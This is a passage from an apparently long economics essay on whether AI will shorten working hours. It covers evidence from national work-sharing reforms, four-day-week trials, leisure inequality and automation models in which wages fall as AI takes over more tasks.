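**Germany.** From 1985, West German unions negotiated shorter standard weeks, one industry at a time. *The Response of Wages and Actual Hours Worked* (Hunt 1996) found that hourly pay rose by 2 to 3% for each hour cut. An hour is 2.5% of a 40-hour week, so workers kept their monthly earnings. *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (Hunt 1999) compared industries that cut hours by different amounts. An earlier version estimated that each hour cut between 1984 and 1989 increased jobs by 0.3 to 0.7% and reduced total hours by 2 to 3%. The results for 1990 to 1994 were worse, and the published article concludes that work-sharing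 may have reduced employment over the whole decade.

A 1998 law cut France's standard week from 39 hours to 35 and became binding on larger firms in 2000. Take-home monthly pay stayed the same, and firms received a fairly generous cut in the social security contributions they pay for low-skilled staff. Batut and colleagues review the research. Firms that moved early gained jobs relative to others, but they also got the cut in contributions, so it is unclear whether that or the shorter week created the jobs. A comparison between French regions found no effect on employment. After France's earlier cut, from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, affected workers became more likely to lose their jobs.

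The effects of a shorter week are easier to isolate in Portugal because the government offered firms no subsidy. A 1996 law cut the standard week from 44 hours to 40 by 1998 and forbade employers to lower monthly pay. *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Asai, Lopes and Tondini, 2024) compares firms that had at least one affected worker with firms that had none, before and after the law. Average hours in affected firms fell by about two and a half a week, or 6%, and hourly pay rose by 6%. Employers did not make up the time with overtime, which carried a premium of 50% for the first hour and 75% for the next.

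These firms ended up with about 2% fewer employees and 4% lower sales than the others. Sales per hour worked rose by 4.4%, which offset most of the extra cost. Employers dismissed hardly anyone but hired fewer people, which hurt those looking for work, the group that work-sharing is supposed to help.

Other Portuguese firms had cut their hours through collective agreements in the years before the law. Hourly pay also rose in those firms, but productivity rose by as much, and neither employment nor sales fell. Asai and colleagues think this is probably because firms that could shorten the week cheaply agreed to do it first, and the law then required it of firms for which it was expensive.

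An older study of the same law found that employment grew faster in the regions and industries the law affected most. Both this and the firm-level result could be true if new firms opened or unaffected ones expanded, but the two results may also conflict.

Batut and colleagues pooled the French and Portuguese reforms with those of Italy, Belgium and Slovenia, using data on 32 industries in 23 countries from 1995 to 2007. Within each country that cut hours, they compared industries where many people worked longer than the new limit with industries where few did. Hours per worker fell by about 1.3% more in the more affected industries. If employers had hired enough people to replace the lost hours, employment would have risen by about 1.3%. It fell by about 2.5%, a change within the margin of error of zero, and most versions of their calculation rule out a rise that large.

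The method measures only differences between industries. If a shorter week made the whole country richer or poorer, all industries would share the effect and the method would not detect it.

Since July 2018, South Korea has limited the working week to 52 hours including overtime, down from 68. Employers who break the limit risk two years in prison. The government phased in the limit by firm size, but hours soon fell in firms it did not yet cover. *Effects of a national work hours restriction in a high hours country* (Lee, 2022) therefore compares groups of workers by the share who had worked more than 52 hours a week before the limit, which ranged from under 1% to 86%.

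In a group where a fifth of the men had done so, full-time men's weeks became 51 minutes shorter than in a group where nobody had. Their hourly pay rose by 3.4% more and their monthly pay by 1.7% more, perhaps because the government paid firms to protect salaries. Total employment did not change significantly, even though the government also paid large firms about $480 a month for each person they hired to replace lost hours. *Effects of the 52-hour Workweek Policy on Working Hours and Employment* (Kang and Park, 2023) used a survey of employers and also found slightly shorter hours and no significant change in regular jobs.

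Carcillo, Hijzen and Thewissen (2023), in *The Limitations of Overtime Limits to Reduce Long Working Hours*, found that more employees in Korea moved from ordinary full-time weeks to weeks of 41 to 52 hours, probably because their firms gave them the overtime that others could no longer do. The work was shared only among people who already had jobs. The sharing was also incomplete, since many Koreans still worked more than 52 hours a week.

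| Reform | Hourly pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, union agreements from 1985 (Hunt) | +2 to 3% per hour cut | Slightly up at first, possibly down over ten years |
| Portugal, law of 1996 (Asai and colleagues) | +6% | −2% |
| Portugal, earlier agreements (Asai and colleagues) | Up, matched by productivity | No fall |
| Five European laws (Batut and colleagues) | Up by about 1.5%, not significant | Down by about 2.5%, not significant |
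| South Korea, 52-hour limit (Lee) | +3.4% where a fifth of men exceeded it | No significant change |

Pay is the main reason for these disappointing results. Workers rarely accept lower monthly pay, so a shorter week makes each hour more expensive, and employers buy fewer hours. Many economists also object that work-sharing assumes there is a fixed amount of work to divide up, an assumption they call the lump-of-labour fallacy.

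That objection is weaker in Tabarrok's example, where AI has cut the amount of work and the question is who keeps what remains. None of these reforms tested that situation. They cut the week by a few hours in economies where technology was not removing nearly as much work, and economists judged them by whether firms hired more people. A shorter week might save existing jobs even if it creates no new ones. If AI raises output per hour, employers can also afford higher hourly pay without losing sales. The Portuguese firms that signed early agreements managed this, but the others did not quite.

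### The four-day-week trials

Campaigners for shorter hours now talk less about creating jobs than about health and family life, and they favour the four-day week. Its usual form, according to *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week*, is "100–80–100", meaning full pay for 80% of the hours in return for full output. It differs from part-time work, which cuts pay, and from squeezing 40 hours into four long days. To maintain full output, staff have to produce 25% more per hour.

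The largest study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each organisation first spent about eight weeks cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted time, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. Employees answered questions about their wellbeing just before the shorter week began and again after six months. HealthDay reports that the researchers compared their answers with those of about 290 employees at 12 companies that kept their normal hours.

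People's weeks shortened by about five hours on average, less than a full eight-hour day, and those whose weeks shrank by eight hours or more reported the largest gains. According to The Jerusalem Post, the average burnout score fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale of 0 to 10. Mental and physical health improved by less. The gains were still there a year after the trial began, so novelty probably doesn't explain them, and more than 90% of the companies kept the shorter week.

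I trust the direction of these results more than their size. The employees knew the trial's purpose and wanted to keep their Fridays off, which gave them a reason to answer favorably. Experts consulted for Science Media Centre's *Global study finds 4-day work week linked to improved wellbeing* add that many participating organizations were non-profits and that the coaching before the trial probably mattered a good deal.

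The companies also volunteered. A firm that suspects it cannot do five days' work in four does not sign up, so the 90% that carried on are weak evidence about the firms that stayed out. This difference mattered in Portugal, where a 40-hour week did not reduce jobs or sales at firms that adopted it by agreement, but did at firms that the law later forced to follow.

The study did not measure what the companies produced, so it did not test the second "100". *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) cites an earlier trial of 33 businesses whose revenue rose by 8% over the six-month trial and was 38% higher than in the same months a year before. The 38% figure is nearly useless as a measure of the four-day week's effect, because the earlier year was a pandemic year and the trial had no comparison group.

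Other trials have similar gaps. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of the research, covers a 2022 British trial at 61 companies with about 2,900 staff, only 1,682 of whom completed the final survey. It also describes the trials in Iceland from 2015 to 2020, with about 2,500 public employees. Their hours fell from 40 a week to 35 or 36, though most newspapers call these four-day-week trials. The employees reported less stress and more time with their families, but the evaluation did not adjust for other differences between them and the 354 people in the comparison group.

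### Forecasts by company heads

Several well-known executives expect AI to shorten the working week, as unions once did. Schawbel lists Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, who predicts a week of three and a half or four days within a few decades; the financier Anthony Scaramucci, who expects three or four days within our lifetimes; and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, who has raised the possibility of a two-day week.

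These forecasts imply very different rates of decline in working hours. Going from a five-day week to a four-day week over thirty years means cutting hours by about 0.7% a year, which is faster than the long-run trend but slower than France and Germany managed for several decades after the war. Reaching a two-day week in the same time would require cuts of 3% a year, which no country has come near.

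AI has not yet saved the average worker enough time for a weekly day off. Workers in the surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming save an average of 52 minutes a week, about a ninth of an eight-hour day. But 9% of the workers whom Lazer and colleagues surveyed said AI saved them eight hours a week or more, enough for a four-day week if their employers gave the time back.

Employers mostly plan to use the time AI saves to get more work done. *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an executive at the data company Dun & Bradstreet who says that AI cut eight hours of work to two and that he can now get 20 hours of work as a result. The US head of the accounting firm KPMG expects the firm to handle more business and employ more people. Mark Dixon, who runs the office company IWG, told Schawbel that businesses cannot afford to pay the same wages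 for fewer hours while their costs are rising. Dimon's own bank ordered its staff back to the office five days a week in 2025.

Some research for campaigners is more hopeful. *How AI Could Spell a 4-Day Workweek for 25% of Workers* (O'Sullivan, 2024) reports a forecast by the think tank Autonomy and a Canadian work-time centre that AI could allow a quarter of Canadian workers a four-day week within ten years. The forecast comes from matching jobs to a score for AI exposure, so it describes what employers could do. The article also cites a survey in which 93% of American firms that had fully integrated AI had adopted or were considering a four-day week, against 41% of firms without AI. Most of that 93% must have been only considering it, as the average American working week has not changed.

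What governments and companies have actually adopted is more modest, and hardly any of it has to do with AI:

- In Iceland, 86% of workers now have shorter hours or have gained the right to them, mainly through union agreements that followed the trials.
- More than 2.7 million British workers, almost 11%, say they work a four-day week, though some of them may do longer days or earn less for it.
- Tokyo's government lets its employees choose a four-day week, and Dubai's offers one in summer.
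- South Korea subsidises small and medium-sized firms that move to four and a half days, according to the newsletter asiabits.
- The technology company Bolt and the British web host Krystal tried four days and went back to five.

In the United States, the car workers' union demanded a 32-hour week at full pay in its 2023 strike but settled without it. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in 2024 to lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours to 32 over four years without loss of pay, arguing in part that workers should share in the gains from AI. Congress did not pass it, and Schawbel does not expect a federal law of this kind soon.

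A national threshold is also poorly suited to gains this uneven. It would apply equally to a programmer whom AI saves a day a week and to a cleaner whom it saves no time, and the cleaner's employer would have to pay 25% more per hour with no time savings to offset it. Agreements between unions and individual employers avoid this problem, and in Portugal they shortened the week without job losses. But they reach only workers who have a union or some other bargaining power, and most American private-sector workers have neither.

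## Who receives AI's gains and what that does to hours

A four-day week at full pay gives workers all of AI's savings as time off. The same gain could instead go to workers as money, or to customers, the employer's shareholders or the company that supplies the AI. The effect on working hours differs in each case.

Suppose a woman earns £20 an hour for a 40-hour week, and AI lets her do the same job in 36 hours. Her output per hour rises by 11%. If she still works 40 hours, she produces extra work that would previously have cost about £89 in wages. In the table, the whole gain goes to one recipient at a time. The table assumes that her employer can sell the extra work and that she cuts her hours by 0.2% for each 1% rise in pay, as Boppart and Krusell's historical estimate predicts.

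| Who receives the gain | Her hourly pay | Her week | Who else might work less |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker, as time | £22.22 | 36 hours | Nobody |
| The worker, as money | £22.22 | About 39 hours if she can choose, otherwise 40 | Nobody |
| Customers, as lower prices | £20 | 40 hours, or about 39 if all prices fall | Customers, slightly |
| The employer, as profit | £20 | 40 hours | Shareholders |
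| The AI supplier, as fees | £20 | 40 hours | The supplier's shareholders |

At £22.22 an hour, she would choose to work about 39 hours and earn about £870. If her employer gives her a 36-hour week at her old weekly pay, she may look for overtime or a second job. If her contract fixes the week at 40 hours, she earns £889 but gets no extra time off.

Lower prices help her only as a customer. If only her industry cuts prices by 10%, she gains almost nothing, since she buys little of what she makes. If every industry cuts prices by 10%, her £800 buys what £889 used to, and she has the same reasons to shorten her week as after a pay rise. Cleaners would gain just as much, even though AI does little of their work.

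If the gain goes to profit, the worker has no reason to change her hours, but shareholders receive £89 without any change in what an hour of their own work earns. They get the income effect without the substitution effect, so £89 in dividends should shorten a person's week more than £89 in higher pay. A shareholder who also earned £20 an hour would work between 27 minutes and a little over two hours less a week if she responded as Swedish and American lottery winners did. Many shareholders are retired or earn far more than £20 an hour, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

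An employer that pays its AI supplier £89 a week for each user only breaks even. How much a supplier can charge depends on its rivals. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) compares competing suppliers with a monopoly. The monopoly charges more, so AI spreads more slowly and replaces fewer workers, but there is also less extra output to share.

Jackson and Kanik's model divides workers by how they relate to AI. As AI improves, workers whose tasks it can do, such as translators and routine programmers, earn less in absolute terms. Pay for doctors, teachers and others whom AI helps without replacing grows in line with national output, and pay for those who build AI grows faster. The model keeps everyone's hours fixed, but the historical estimate suggests how they might change. A translator whose hourly pay fell by 20% would want to work almost 42 hours instead of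 40, while a teacher whose pay rose by 20% would want to work between 38 and 39.

### Slow pay growth and the American week

Friedman thinks Keynes was wrong about hours because he was wrong about ordinary incomes. After inflation, the median American family's income grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, but by 0.3% a year from 1973 to 2012. The financial crisis lowered the later figure, but growth from 1973 to the 2007 peak was still only 0.6% a year. Over a century, income rises almost 16-fold at 2.8% a year and by about a third at 0.3%.

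Output per head kept growing throughout. Friedman gives several reasons why so little of this growth reached the median family. Replacing worn-out and obsolete equipment took just under 16% of American output in 2013, up from just under 10% in 1929, and defence's share rose by about four percentage points over the same period. The largest reason was inequality. In 2013 dollars, the average hourly pay of private-sector workers below supervisor level rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, but was $20.13 in 2013.

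The changes in hours fit the historical estimate in size as well as timing. Hourly pay rose 2.1% a year between 1947 and 1973, so hours should have fallen by about 0.4% a year. Annual hours per employed American did fall at about that rate between 1950 and 1979. Pay then fell by 5% over forty years, which should have lengthened the week by about 1%, and the week barely changed. However, the factory week had already settled at around forty hours soon after the war, when pay was growing fastest, so much of the later fall in annual hours must have come from holidays, part-time work or changes in who had jobs.

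Friedman accepts that even slow growth should have shortened the week a little. He thinks habit, comparison with neighbours and new necessities such as the car used up that growth.

His explanation implies that Americans whose pay grew most should have gained the most free time. Aguiar and Hurst (2008), in *The Increase in Leisure Inequality*, found the opposite using time diaries from 1965, 1985 and 2003–05. Their measure of leisure includes sleep, meals and washing, which is why the totals are so large. The table shows men's weekly hours, adjusted for changes in age and family.

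| Men's schooling | 1965 | 1985 | 2003–05 | Change since 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 104.3 | 104.9 | 113.0 | +8.7 |
| High-school diploma | 101.2 | 107.3 | 107.9 | +6.7 |
| Some college | 98.6 | 104.1 | 104.4 | +5.8 |
| College degree | 101.9 | 105.8 | 99.7 | −2.2 |

Until 1985, men had similar amounts of leisure whatever their schooling. Over the next twenty years, while graduates' pay pulled ahead, men without a diploma gained eight hours of leisure a week and graduates lost six. Women show the same pattern, but the gap began earlier.

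Aguiar and Hurst attribute 2.0 of the 2.5 hours of weekly leisure that men with at most a high-school education gained after 1985 to a fall in the share with jobs. Joblessness explains only about a quarter of the widening leisure gap between them and more educated men, however, because the more educated men lost leisure while most of them kept their jobs. Among men with jobs in 2003–05, the less educated did only an hour less paid work a week but had four hours more leisure. They did less housework, childcare and studying, and watched four hours more television.

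Friedman's explanation still fits ordinary workers, whose pay stagnated and whose paid workweeks stayed about the same length, but it doesn't fit graduates. Their pay grew, so their workweeks should have kept shrinking if slow pay growth were the only obstacle.

Europe also doesn't fit this explanation well. Friedman notes that inequality widened in nearly all rich countries, and that most economists therefore look for causes common to all of them, above all technology that favours skilled workers. Those causes should then have stopped the European week from shrinking too. But European hours kept falling relative to American ones, and some unions, such as the German ones, took part of their members' gains as shorter hours instead of higher pay. Slow pay growth weakens the desire for a shorter week, but unions and governments can still shorten it, as they did in Europe.

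### How the best paid came to work the longest

In the 1890s, the worst-paid tenth of American workers worked nearly 11 hours a day and the best-paid tenth almost 9, according to *Shorter Hours Raise Living Standard of the Poor* (1998), an NBER summary of research by the economist Dora Costa. By 1991, the worst paid worked about 7.5 hours and the best paid about 8.5. Costa's *The Wage and the Length of the Work Day* finds that the differences had become small by 1973 and that the best paid began working longer days than the worst paid after that.

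Costa argues that workers in the 1890s cut their hours sharply when they could afford to. Between 1890 and 1919, real wages rose by 43% and the working day fell from ten hours to eight. If higher pay caused the whole reduction, the elasticity of hours with respect to pay was about −0.6, three times the historical estimate. That is surely too large, because unions and a wartime shortage of workers also shortened the day. Costa thinks that once low-paid workers had an eight-hour day, they were less short of time, so further pay rises shortened their day less.

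This explains why low earners caught up, but not why high earners began to work longer. NBER's *Why High Earners Work Longer Hours* (2006) reports that the share of college-educated men working at least 50 hours a week rose from 22.2% in 1980 to 30.5% in 2001. Between 1979 and 2002, the share of men working long weeks rose by 14.4 percentage points among the best-paid fifth and fell by 6.7 points among the worst-paid fifth.

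*The Expanding Workweek?* (Kuhn and Lozano, 2006) attributes the rise in long hours among salaried men to a larger reward for extra hours. Salaried men rarely get overtime pay, but long hours can bring a bonus, a promotion or a better job elsewhere. In the early 1980s, a salaried man who worked 55 hours a week earned 10.5% more than a similar man who worked 40. By the early 2000s, he earned 24.5% more. Working 55 hours instead of 40 is 37.5% more work, so the reward for each extra hour rose from about 28% of his normal hourly pay to about 65%. Pay for a 40-hour week hardly grew over the same period. Salaried men therefore had little extra income to spend on free time but a much stronger reason to work long hours.

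These figures compare different men, and the ones who work 55 hours may be more ambitious or more able. If employers began to pay more for ability in those years, the premium would have grown even without an increase in the value of long hours themselves. Kuhn and Lozano ruled out several other explanations, including declining unions, rising education and technology that makes it easier to work from home.

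Their result qualifies the worked example, because workers can receive the whole gain from AI and still work longer weeks. A flat 11% pay rise would probably shorten the week slightly. If employers instead paid the same money as prizes to whoever finished the most projects, some staff would use AI to finish more projects and also work longer hours.

### Who would get the free time from AI

High earners still have the least leisure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that full-time workers in the top quarter of earnings had 3.71 hours a day of leisure and sport in 2025, against 4.20 hours in the bottom quarter. That is a gap of almost three and a half hours a week. (The second-lowest quarter had the most, at 4.43 hours a day.)

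AI saves the most time in professional and office jobs. At the rates American workers report, it saves someone in computing or mathematics about an hour in a 40-hour week and someone in personal services about ten minutes. High earners have less leisure than low earners, so if workers took these savings as time off, the leisure gap would shrink by up to a quarter. Overall inequality would still grow, because high earners would gain more time as well as having more money.

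There is little sign so far that workers are taking the time AI saves them as leisure. Danish workers mostly moved that time to other tasks, and in the American time diaries, people in jobs more exposed to AI work longer. AI could also widen the leisure gap by removing jobs in call centres or routine office work. The people who lost those jobs would have much more leisure, as many less educated men did after 1985.

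One group of high earners has recently cut its hours, for reasons that probably have little to do with AI. Ariel Binder of the American Institute for Boys and Men found that college-educated fathers with a child under six did six fewer hours of paid work a week in the three years to 2024 than in the three years to 2019, before the pandemic, and 4.4 more hours of housework and childcare (Carrier Management, 2026). Remote work may have helped, because 51% of employed graduates work at home for at least part of a working day, compared with 19% of those whose education ended with high school. Most of the fathers' extra time went to housework and childcare, so their measured leisure would have risen only slightly.

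Equal amounts of free time can also differ in value. The economist Almudena Sevilla and her co-authors suggest that well-educated people use their bargaining power to take time off in longer stretches and at the same times as their friends and families (reported in Medical Xpress, 2012). A programmer who saves an hour might leave early on Friday to meet her husband. A shop assistant whose manager sets her shifts with software might get the same hour as a gap on Tuesday afternoon.

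### What income figures leave out

Suppose two firms adopt the same AI. One cuts the week from 40 hours to 36 and keeps weekly pay the same, while the other keeps the 40-hour week and raises pay by 11%. Income statistics would show an 11% gain for the second firm's staff and none for the first's. If every employer in a country followed the first firm, median family income, the measure Friedman uses, would not grow.

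Costa concludes in *The Unequal Work Day* that wage data may understate how much the lives of the poor improved, because they leave out time off work. Between the 1890s and 1991, the worst paid tenth of American workers gained about three and a half hours off work a day, and the best paid gained about half an hour. Low-paid workers used to make up for part of the wage gap by working longer, which made earnings more equal. Differences in hours now make earnings less equal, and Costa attributes 26% of the inequality in men's earnings between 1973 and 1991 to them.

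Aguiar and Hurst (2006) estimate in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* that the leisure Americans had gained since 1965 was equivalent to five to ten extra weeks of holiday a year, worth 8 to 9% of Americans' total consumption spending in 2003. They describe the growing inequality in leisure as a mirror image of the growing inequality in wages.

Low earners' extra leisure does not cancel out their lower income. A high earner who is free to choose her hours could work as little as a low earner and still have more money, so if she works longer, she must prefer to. Much of the low earners' extra leisure was probably not a choice. In 2003–05, less educated men had about 104 hours of leisure a week if they had a job, 128 if they were unemployed and 144 if a disability kept them from working. Valuing leisure at $20 an hour would therefore misleadingly count losing a job as a gain of $480 a week.

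Working a shorter week and losing a job both add free time, so any measure of the free time AI creates needs to separate people with jobs from people without them, and ideally record whether they wanted the time.

### When easier work leads to worse jobs

Whether workers can claim a share of the gain depends on their bargaining position, which AI may also change. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) presents a model in which a tool that makes every worker's job easier can lead employers to offer worse jobs. The model's central assumption is that AI makes passable work much easier but excellent work only slightly easier.

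In the model, a firm can see whether a piece of work is good but not how hard the worker tried, and it cannot fine her for bad work. The following numbers are invented but fit the model's assumptions. Good work is worth £1,600 to the firm and bad work is worth nothing. Working carefully costs the worker £250 in effort and always produces good work. Coasting costs her £100 in effort and produces good work three times out of four.

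To get careful work, the firm has to pay her £600 when the result is good. Careful work then leaves her with 600 − 250 = £350, and coasting leaves her with an average of 0.75 × 600 − 100 = £350, so she is just willing to be careful. She could get the equivalent of £200 elsewhere, so this job leaves her £150 better off.

AI then cuts the effort of careful work from £250 to £235 and of coasting from £100 to £60. After subtracting effort, her old pay leaves her £365 if she works carefully and £390 if she coasts, so she coasts. The firm can raise the payment for good work to £700, or give up on careful work and pay her a flat £260, just enough to keep her.

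| | Good job before AI | Good job with AI | Worse job with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | £600 for good work | £700 for good work | £260 for any work |
| Her effort | £250 | £235 | £60 |
| What she is left with | £350 | £465 | £200 |
| The firm's average profit | £1,000 | £900 | £940 |

The firm chooses the worse job, and both it and the worker end up poorer than before AI. The firm would have preferred to keep AI out, but it may not be able to because workers can use a chatbot secretly. The worker gains from using AI until the firm changes her pay.

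The outcome depends on what she could earn elsewhere. If that were £250 instead of £200, the firm would have to pay £310 for the bad job and would earn only £890 from it, so it would keep the good job and pay her £700. Fahn and colleagues therefore argue that unemployment benefits and a strong job market can raise output as well as protect workers. The shift to bad jobs can also reinforce itself. When good jobs earn firms less, firms advertise fewer of them, workers' alternatives get worse, and more firms switch to bad jobs. Total employment can fall as well.

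The central assumption has some support, because AI helped weaker performers most in several experiments. Nobody has yet shown that firms are redesigning jobs in this way. If the model is right, performance pay should shrink where workers have poor alternatives, and pay differences within a job should narrow. Danish earnings had shown no change by the end of 2024, though two years may be too short for firms to redesign jobs.

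The model concerns effort, and its consequences for hours are uncertain. A worker in a worse job has an easier day but less money, so she may want more hours or a second job. Jiang and colleagues also start from the problem that employers can't fully see effort, but they expect AI to make it easier to judge, which lengthens the working day. AI can make effort easier or harder to judge, depending on the job. A firm can easily check how many calls an agent resolved, but a manager can no longer tell from a report's fluent prose how much thought a consultant put into it.

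### Ways to spread the gains as free time

**Wage bargaining** has the best record of turning productivity into shorter weeks without losing jobs, most clearly in the Portuguese firms that cut hours by agreement before the law required it. Employers and workers can match the cut in hours to what AI saves in that workplace, and workers can choose how much to take as pay instead. In the model of Fahn and colleagues, greater bargaining power for workers also makes good jobs more likely to survive, because it gives them a say in how the firm uses AI. German works councils already have a right to be consulted on new workplace technology.

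Collective bargaining over AI's gains leaves out workers who have no bargaining power. It also leaves out unionized workers such as cleaners, who have no AI savings to negotiate over. Without some other mechanism, agreements would shorten the week for people whose jobs AI improves and leave everyone else's hours unchanged.

**Shorter legal weeks** would reach most employees at once. Since the limit applies to colleagues too, nobody loses a promotion by going home first.

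However, a single national limit on hours is a poor fit for uneven time savings, and past reductions in hours seldom created jobs. The usual kind of law, which raises the overtime rate, would also miss many of the people who work longest, because they are salaried and don't receive overtime. Costa doubts that American state laws did much to shorten the working day. Until the 1930s they covered mostly women and a few men in dangerous industries, and most of the reduction had happened by the 1920s.

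**Taxes and transfers** can reach people whom AI does not help at all. Jackson and Kanik calculate what it would take to leave every group of workers better off. Keeping replaceable workers at their old standard of living requires a tax on the people who build AI that first rises and later falls, because as their pay grows, a smaller share of it covers the compensation. Giving replaceable workers an equal share in growth requires a tax that keeps rising. If one company controls the supply of AI, its profits are at first too small to fund the compensation, so the government has to tax high-paid workers as well. Later, a tax on the profits is enough.

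These taxes leave output unchanged in the model only because it holds everyone's hours fixed. When people can choose their hours, an engineer who pays more tax loses less by taking an afternoon off, and a translator who receives a transfer can afford to work less. Both effects would shorten hours, which benefits people who want more free time but reduces revenue the government needs. A transfer that stops when the recipient finds work encourages people to leave jobs entirely, while an equal payment to everyone lets them work shorter weeks and still receive it.

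Friedman would instead spend the money on rebuilding roads, railways and other public works. This would create decently paid jobs for people whose prospects technology has damaged, and everybody would use the results. It would share out the gains as work and public services, and probably raise total working hours.

**Shared ownership of capital** addresses the cases in the first table where profit or fees absorb the gain. The British economist James Meade warned in 1965 that automation would send most income to the owners of machines and leave everyone else competing for jobs as the owners' servants, and he wanted property to be spread far more widely. If all adults held shares in the firms that use and supply AI, they would receive dividends whether or not they had a job or a union. Unlike higher pay, dividends would not increase the income people give up when they take an hour off. Shared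 ownership matters more if the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, keeps falling.

Getting the shares to people would be difficult because ownership is very unequal now and households without savings cannot buy them. A government would have to tax existing owners or buy shares on the public's behalf. Dividends also rise and fall with profits, and a person who cuts her hours in a good year may not be able to get them back in a bad one.

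The payments would also start small. If the 52 minutes a week that AI saves the average American worker all became profit and everyone received an equal share, each share would be worth about 52 minutes' pay. If people responded to this income as lottery winners do to theirs, they would work 5 to 26 minutes less a week. Even with the larger response, the payment would have to be about 18 times as large to give the average worker an extra day off each week.

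## Working hours if AI can do most jobs

If AI could do most paid work, rather than just save each worker a few minutes at a time, the gains could be large enough for people to work much less. However, workers might no longer receive those gains through their pay. Richer societies have usually worked less because their workers earned more per hour, but in economists' models of near-complete automation, hourly pay can fall while output soars.

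### How output can rise while pay falls

Economists usually study automation with the task model, which treats production as a list of tasks that firms give to people or machines, whichever costs less. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) describes two opposing effects when a machine takes over a task. The product gets cheaper, so firms sell more of it and need more people for the tasks that machines still can't do (the productivity effect). But the people who used to do the automated task now compete for the remaining ones (the displacement effect). Average pay rises only while the productivity effect is larger.

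Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive a formula for this. Let w be hourly pay, Y output per worker and Φ (phi) the share of tasks that machines do. λ (lambda) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They set it below 1, because a car with twice the welding and no brakes is no use to anybody. As long as labour is scarcer than machinery, the formula amounts to

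change in pay = 1/λ × (rise in output − fall in the share of tasks left for people), all in per cent,

or, in symbols, dw/w = (1/λ) × [dY/Y − dΦ/(1 − Φ)].

Suppose there are ten units of machinery for each unit of labour, and λ is 0.5. If the share of tasks done by machines rises from 50% to 51%, output rises by 3.3% and the human share falls by 2%, from 50% to 49%, so pay rises by about 2.6%. If the mach­ine share rises from 80% to 81%, output rises by 2.3% but the human share falls by 5%, from 20% to 19%, so pay falls by about 5.6%. The table follows this hypothetical economy through the full range of automation, with output and pay before automation set to 1.

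| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Hourly pay | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| All | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Pay peaks when machines can do about 70% of tasks. Once they can do all tasks, a worker earns only what it costs to have a machine do the same work. Her pay is then no higher than before automation, although output has risen elevenfold.

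The effect on workers also depends on how much the software saves. If it does a task for £19 that a worker did for £20, the worker loses the task and customers gain almost nothing. Economists call such inventions "so-so" technologies, and these are the most likely to lower pay. If the software does the task for £1, the saving is large enough to create considerable demand for other work.

*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that most task models assume displaced workers move straight into other jobs, perhaps at lower pay. In reality, people spend months unemployed, lack the right skills, or meet employers who won't cut wages. Workers who would take a pay cut in the model can therefore end up unemployed, which reduces working hours.

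### A race between automation and investment

The table holds the amount of machinery fixed. In practice, automation makes machinery more profitable, so people build more of it, and that raises the value of the tasks only humans can do. Korinek and Suh describe pay as the outcome of a race between automation and this buildup of machinery. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that the highest level AI can reach grows exponentially.

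With the parameter values used in one economic model, pay grows by 2% a year in the long run if machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Pay grows fastest, at 18% a year, if they take over 9%. If they take over 14%, pay growth drops to 8%, and if they take over more than 18%, pay collapses and stays low. Drawing on these scenarios, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that wages may fall if automation goes too quickly, even if some tasks always remain for people.

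The other possibility is that no tasks remain. A human brain has finite computing power, so there may be a limit to how complex human work can be. AI that passes that limit can do everything people can, which is how Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence (AGI). They simulate AGI arriving after 20 years and after five. In the 20-year case, pay rises a little and then collapses before AI can do the last task. In the five-year case, pay collapses after about three years. Output then grows by 18% a year, and nearly all of it goes to owners of capital.

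With the model's starting values, hourly pay collapses to about 36% of its initial level. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Pay also collapses in that scenario, then starts to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, labour eventually stops being scarce even if automation is slow. When they let AI speed up research, pay recovers and then rises without limit. Both assumptions are plausible, but Korinek and Suh did not model them together.

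### Pay tied to the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI eventually learns to do all valuable work if given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which doesn't have to.

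AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because the computing is worth more elsewhere. Either way, nobody is paid more than the cost of the computing that could replace them. If £15 of computing could do an hour of an accountant's work, a firm won't pay her £16 an hour. Output keeps growing with computing power, while pay settles at a fixed level and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

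The cap on labour's share of income could take a long time to fall. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers about 10^21. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, the world's eight billion people would supply at least 80,000 times as much computing as its computers. Even if computing power doubled every year, the cap would take 16 years or more to fall to a half. But programs may need far less computing than a brain, and then the cap would fall much sooner.

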